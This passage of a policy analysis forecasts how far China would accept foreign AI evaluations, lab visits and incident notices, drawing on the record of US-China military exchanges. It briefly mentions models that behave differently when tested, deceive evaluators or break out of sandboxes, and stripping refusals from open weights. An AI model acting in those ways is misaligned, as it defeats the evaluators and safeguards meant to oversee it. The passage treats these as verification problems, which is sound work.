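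On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian made similar suggestions. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred technical exchanges on evaluation, as well as joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI accidents. In a parallel exercise, the two governments might each work through the same accident at home, such as a runaway program shutting down a port, and then compare their decisions without having to show each other their AI models.

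Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include model-evaluation methods, red-teaming and incident reports in a mutual exchange. But she wrote that China would not accept risk assessments or technology reviews "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. In the paper on military transparency, Lieutenant Colonel Lu made much the same complaint about who writes the rules. The objection is stronger for AI because the two countries are still choosing the tests, and China could insist on writing half of them.

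Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, came closer to proposing inspections. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Verification would presumably require some access to developers or their computers, but Roytburg's account of the speech contains no details of how it would work.

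Amodei was poorly placed to persuade Beijing because he had also argued that the United States should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state media dismissed his earlier warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage. Trump had called similar fears a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each government suspected that caution would benefit the other, but the same proposals couldn't have given both countries an advantage over each other.

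Chinese officials have welcomed dialogue in general terms but have not publicly taken up a proposal to admit foreign testers. The scholars who have responded wrote in a personal capacity. None of them works for an AI company, which matters because the companies would have to let the testers in.

Some unofficial contacts have produced agreement in more general terms. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy recognised that AI posed systemic risks "that no single country can address alone", according to NCUSCR (2025), the committee that later hosted Bessent's speech. This gives some support for cooperation but doesn't help settle who may test what.

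Technological rivalry also gives China a familiar reason for caution. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the Americans want to manage AI risks jointly while keeping their lead. Bessent said much the same after Shenzhen, arguing that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chinese officials could fairly ask why China should show its unreleased models to a government that is trying to slow its progress. American officials could have the same doubt about showing their companies' models to a country that is trying to catch up.

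### What outsiders can test already

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Beijing has promoted such open models to the rest of the world, while American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, whose weights they do not publish.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to one of these open Chinese models, and could see for itself how the model performed without anyone in China having to arrange a visit.

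This kind of access is better than a hosted evaluation for testing the published model itself. A tester can make 3,000 or three million attempts without a host watching, and can retrain a copy to see how easily someone could remove the model's refusals. But most questions about the company behind the model remain open.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it from published weights? |
|---|---|
| Could this model help a hacker? | Largely, with their own tests |
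| Could a criminal remove its refusals? | Yes, by trying it on a copy |
| Does the company have a stronger model that it hasn't released? | No |
| What data and methods did the company use in training? | Mostly only if the company says |
| How much computing power does it have? | No, though the model's size is a rough clue |
| Who can copy an unreleased model, and who could stop a dangerous experiment? | No |

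Unreleased models probably matter most to a foreign government, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Internal safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. A tester can find that a published model refuses to help make a poison, but cannot find out whether the company tested it before release, who saw the results, or whether a manager overruled them.

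Foreigners can study China's open models without permission, just as they can study satellite pictures of its missile silos, but Chinese companies publish the models by choice. In this respect the companies are more open than OpenAI and Anthropic, so the old American complaint that the US shows more than it sees doesn't fully apply to AI. Publication is still selective, like China's military parades, because each company decides which models to release and when, but anyone can test a published model thoroughly.

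American aims could make this kind of openness harder to keep. Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching groups outside government control, and after Shenzhen he complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Anyone can download published weights, including those groups. If American negotiators persuaded China to keep its strongest models closed, criminals would find them harder to get, but foreign testers would need an invitation to examine them.

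## What does the military record predict for AI visits and evaluations?

If China treats AI as it has treated its armed forces, it will accept incident notices and exchanges of testing methods, send experts to American laboratories and offer tours of its own. It almost certainly won't let foreigners choose which tests to run on unreleased models whose weights it plans to keep private. These predictions are inferences from a record that covers ships, missiles and troops. AI developers differ from armies in ways that probably make China a little more open about AI than about its armed forces, though mostly about models it was going to publish anyway.

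### Five measures, from most to least likely

Each percentage below is a rough judgement of the chance that China would carry out the measure by the end of 2028 if Washington offered equal terms. High confidence means new evidence probably wouldn't change the estimate much.

| Measure | Closest military precedent | Chance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working incident channel, with notices | The defence hotline; launch notices to Russia | 90% | High |
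| Exchange of testing methods | Briefings on policy documents under the 2014 memorandum | 80% | Fairly high |
| Chinese experts visit American laboratories | Chinese officers' tours of American bases | 75% | Medium |
| Ceremonial tour of a Chinese laboratory | Showcase units, the missile force headquarters, the *Liaoning* | 65% | Medium |
| Foreign evaluators choose their own tests of unreleased Chinese models whose weights the developer doesn't plan to publish | Unscripted PLA training, which Americans hardly ever saw | 5% | Fairly high |

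China has agreed to an AI incident channel with the US, but the two governments still have to build it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

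The record of the military hotline suggests that China will set up a channel but may not use it when it matters most. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, seems to expect something similar. According to the summary of the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China's handling of Covid-19 suggests that after a major security incident it would "shut the door rather than share what happened". The chance that China would promptly and candidly report a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory is therefore perhaps 25%.

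Exchanging testing methods requires little of either side, and Treasury Secretary Bessent already expects it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested some subjects at a Brookings discussion in October. They included how to examine a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and how to build sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain a model during testing. But an exchange can convey little. In 2011 the PLA briefed the Americans on a white paper it had already published, and a Chinese team could similarly present a published safety framework.

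In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. The visitors seem to have supplied much of the information. A delegation from a Chinese developer or ministry would probably ask to see more, and would have more trouble getting in.

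A foreign evaluator who chose the tests would have more access than the rules give independent evaluators within China. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) goes much further, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Beijing would have to explain why foreigners should get similar access before independent Chinese evaluators did.

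### The nuclear site visits

In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, including the US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. One would not have expected this from the military record. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites one source as saying that China had raised the idea and that the Americans would also be open to discussing visits to test sites. The Straits Times' *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* notes that the talks were informal and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

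If the source is right, China suggested hosting visits as well as making them, in a field where it has been very secretive. That counts against the simple claim that China resists visits. It fits the earlier finding that Chinese weapons scientists were more willing than missile officers to receive Americans, and a laboratory tour would not reveal where missiles are located.

Chinese commentary distinguishes visits to nuclear facilities from inspections. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site Guancha, stresses that the two countries have not agreed to check each other's sites and describes the aim as understanding and mutual trust. It adds that in March China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the "816" nuclear site in Chongqing, which is retired and therefore carries little risk to show to foreigners.

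Former American officials told CNN that China may have floated the idea to create a good mood before a summit. Hu's acceptance of the invitation to General Jing in 2006 also required nothing of China until someone had to set a date. The nuclear report is a reason to raise the estimated chance of a Chinese laboratory tour from about 50% to 65%, but it hardly changes the 5% estimate for foreign evaluators.

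### Who gains from a visit?

A country that is behind can learn more from mutual visits than it gives away. Suppose an American laboratory uses ten valuable techniques that a Chinese one lacks, and the Chinese laboratory uses four that the American one lacks. If visitors pick up a fifth of what is new to them, the Chinese learn two techniques on average and the Americans learn 0.8. Both gain, but the Chinese laboratory narrows the gap by 1.2 techniques.

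China may therefore ask for more visits than it offers, and Washington may refuse them. Some Americans are already paying attention to reciprocity. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, told a conference on 2 November to "be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her advice closely resembles the Pentagon's complaint about visits to the PLA.

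The Americans may not mainly want techniques, however. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials see the AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington might accept losing a few techniques to learn how far China had got. That trade could suit both sides, but a Chinese official who read that Americans hoped to learn about China's vulnerabilities would have the same reason for caution as a PLA officer asked about his missiles.

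Jing's invitation to Nebraska doesn't fit this reasoning very well, since he would have been the visitor. The PLA may have worried about what it would be expected to offer in return. If so, China will more readily send scholars and engineers, whose visits create little obligation to reciprocate, than an official who makes AI policy.

### Does the analogy hold?

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. China Daily reports that he cited differences in how the two governments see the risks and a lack of the data needed for such negotiations. His objection applies more strongly to treaties than to visits, because governments have to agree on what to count before they can set a limit, but not before they visit each other's laboratories.

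Other analysts think past agreements can help. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers, draw lessons from earlier cooperation and discuss how to turn goals for AI into claims that can be checked. They caution that the available methods vary in maturity. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks dialogue on AI could serve as a confidence-building measure, but he suspects that September's limited results were close to the most the relationship can bear.

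Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Lieutenant Colonel Lu's complaint that strong countries use transparency to contain weaker ones rests on the same fear of being kept behind. The complaint would apply most to evaluations that could delay a Chinese model, and much less to a seminar on testing.

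| How AI differs from the military case | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Private companies build most models | More openness, if Beijing lets them decide |
| Companies want to prove their quality | More tests of models that are for sale |
| Many Chinese models are open | Much more testing of released models, little change for others |
| The capability gap is small | Slightly more willingness to host |
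| Both countries face similar accidents | More notices and shared methods |

China's secrecy laws, military uses of AI, and American legal limits also make the forecast for AI visits and evaluations more pessimistic, because these conditions are similar to those in the military case or worse.

Unlike the PLA, Chinese AI companies have customers to win over. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi, as Maxwell notes. The Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models. A good report from a foreign evaluator might then be worth a lot to Alibaba. This makes Alibaba much closer than a missile force to the seller in economic theory who reveals quality because silence looks bad. But customers want to know about the product on sale, so a company gains little commercially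 from a foreign test of an unreleased model.

Openly released models also give China a reason not to host visitors, because officials can tell foreigners to download the model and test it at home. That is a fair answer for released models, but it may lead Beijing to see less need for evaluations of unreleased ones.

#### How big is the gap?

Recent estimates put Chinese models close behind American ones. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found the top Chinese models about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A September report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put open models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the open models come from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which cites the report.

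Both figures could make the gap look smaller than it is. If an American model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and a Chinese one answers 94, the Chinese model is about 3% behind but makes twice as many mistakes. Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever either country's companies are keeping back. Four months may also be a long time in this industry. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that a six-week delay was "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

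Even so, the AI gap is far smaller than the gap between China's 620 nuclear warheads and the US's 3,700. China has less to learn abroad relative to what it has to hide, so it should ask for a less one-sided exchange. Weakness would also be a poor excuse for refusing to host visits. But China has stayed secretive about its military even after overcoming much of its military weakness, and a close race makes each stolen or borrowed technique more valuable. The smaller gap therefore probably makes China only a little more willing to reciprocate.

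#### Similar fears

Officials in the two countries increasingly worry about the same accidents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists among its concerns models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express. The framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no right of access. The two militaries' shared fear of collisions led to voluntary rules for encounters but no inspections of air bases, so similar fears about AI are more likely to lead to notices and seminars than to outside tests.

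#### Secrecy laws and other limits

China's State Secrets Law covers science and technology as well as defence. The version in force since May 2024 also protects "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if released. Since July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law has explicitly covered documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are unclassified.

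These laws don't ban foreign AI evaluations, but their vagueness is the main obstacle to them. An engineer in Shanghai asked about training data may not know whether it is legal to answer. Saying little is safer, as it was for PLA briefers whom the Foreign Affairs Office monitored. A written list of approved subjects would help the engineer more than a general statement that China welcomes dialogue.

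AI companies' military work makes visits harder in both countries. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI works with the Pentagon under contracts that bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Even with that limit, Chinese evaluators at OpenAI would be visiting a defence contractor. If a Chinese company supplied the PLA, its security officers would object to American visitors for the same reason.

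Section 1201 binds the Pentagon, not private AI companies, but US export rules can still restrict a laboratory visit. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as an export, so a company would need to know which tools its guests might see before letting them in.

A dispute about copying could also complicate evaluations. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the method. Evaluators also have to collect a model's answers, sometimes thousands of them, so an American company might struggle to tell a Chinese evaluator's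 work from the start of a distillation attempt.

### Three days in Shanghai

Suppose six American evaluators plan to spend three days at an AI company in Shanghai, testing whether an unreleased model could break into a power station's computers. Six Chinese evaluators are to run similar tests on an unreleased American model in California six months later.

China could accept in principle and never set a date, as it did with Jing's trip. If it did set one, the company might offer a released model instead of the unreleased one, much as the PLA took Defense Secretary Cohen to a different command centre in 1998. The Americans could download and test a released model without travelling to Shanghai.

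Even with the right model, evaluators could miss rare behaviours because of the testing conditions. Three eight-hour days give them 24 hours of testing. If each attempt takes half an hour and the host runs four copies of the model at once, they get 192 attempts and have about an 18% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. With 64 copies, they get 3,072 attempts and a 95% chance. The number of copies matters much more than an extra day, but negotiators could easily overlook it while arranging logistics such as hotel rooms and visas.

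The return visit may be the part of the plan most likely to be cancelled. China has suspended military or arms control contacts seven times since 1999, or about once every four years. If suspensions came at random, the chance of a new one during the six months between the visits would be 12%. In practice they follow events, and new American chip curbs might now provoke one as easily as an arms sale to Taiwan. After the curbs of November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington might also cancel, for instance if Congress objected to Chinese evaluators in California.

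Scheduling both visits in the same week would remove much of this risk. On the same crude assumption, the chance of a new suspension between them would be about 0.5%. Neither side could make its own visit and then refuse to host the other side's. A suspension before that week would still stop both visits.

Equal scope would mean the same number of evaluators, hours, copies and attempts in each place. Zhou wrote that the PLA accepts exchanges only on an "equal footing", and a Chinese AI company would probably want at least that. Equal terms would leave less to argue about, though they can't make the two visits equally valuable.

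A multilateral sponsor made chemical inspections easier for China to accept. A similar sponsor for AI would be harder to arrange because Trump opposes global rules that could constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. A third country, such as Singapore, might be a better choice. It could supervise both visits, as Saudi Arabia supervised the search of the *Yinhe*, without creating a world regulator.

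**Letting the host company run the visitors' questions** would protect its model weights and code, but it would also let the company prepare for the questions. The visitors could bring 600 sealed questions and draw 200 at random on the first morning. The company would then have little time to prepare and would never see the other 400. It could still fake a result, so the visitors should watch the runs and keep a record of the answers.

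The plan would have the best chance if the Shanghai company already intended to publish the model's weights a few weeks later. The company could give the visitors a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the weights. After publication, the Americans could check that they had tested the same model and repeat any result they doubted. The company would give up only a few weeks of secrecy. China has perhaps a 25% chance of accepting this version by the end of 2028, compared with the 5% in the ranking for models whose weights the developer doesn't plan to publish.

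An American company that keeps its weights closed could not offer Chinese evaluators the same check in California. They would have to trust their hosts more than the Americans had to trust theirs, and Beijing could legitimately complain that the exchange was not reciprocal.

### What would show the forecast wrong

Several events would count against the forecast, some of which may happen well before 2028:

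- A leading Chinese developer lets foreign evaluators choose their own tests of a model that it doesn't plan to publish. That would contradict the lowest estimate in the ranking.
- China refuses to exchange testing methods while its other talks with Washington continue normally.
- China uses the incident channel to report a serious accident at home within hours. The military hotline gives little reason to expect this.
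- Chinese companies offer to host Americans without asking for a return visit, or turn down American invitations that have firm dates. Either would suggest that the reasoning about who gains is wrong.
- Technical exchanges on AI continue undisturbed after an arms sale to Taiwan has stopped military visits.
- American scientists tour a working Chinese nuclear laboratory and choose some of what they see. The estimate for AI evaluations would then look too low.

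The absence of an evaluation won't alone confirm the forecast, because Washington may never propose one. A Chinese refusal would be informative only if the Americans had offered a date, an equal return visit and an American model to test.
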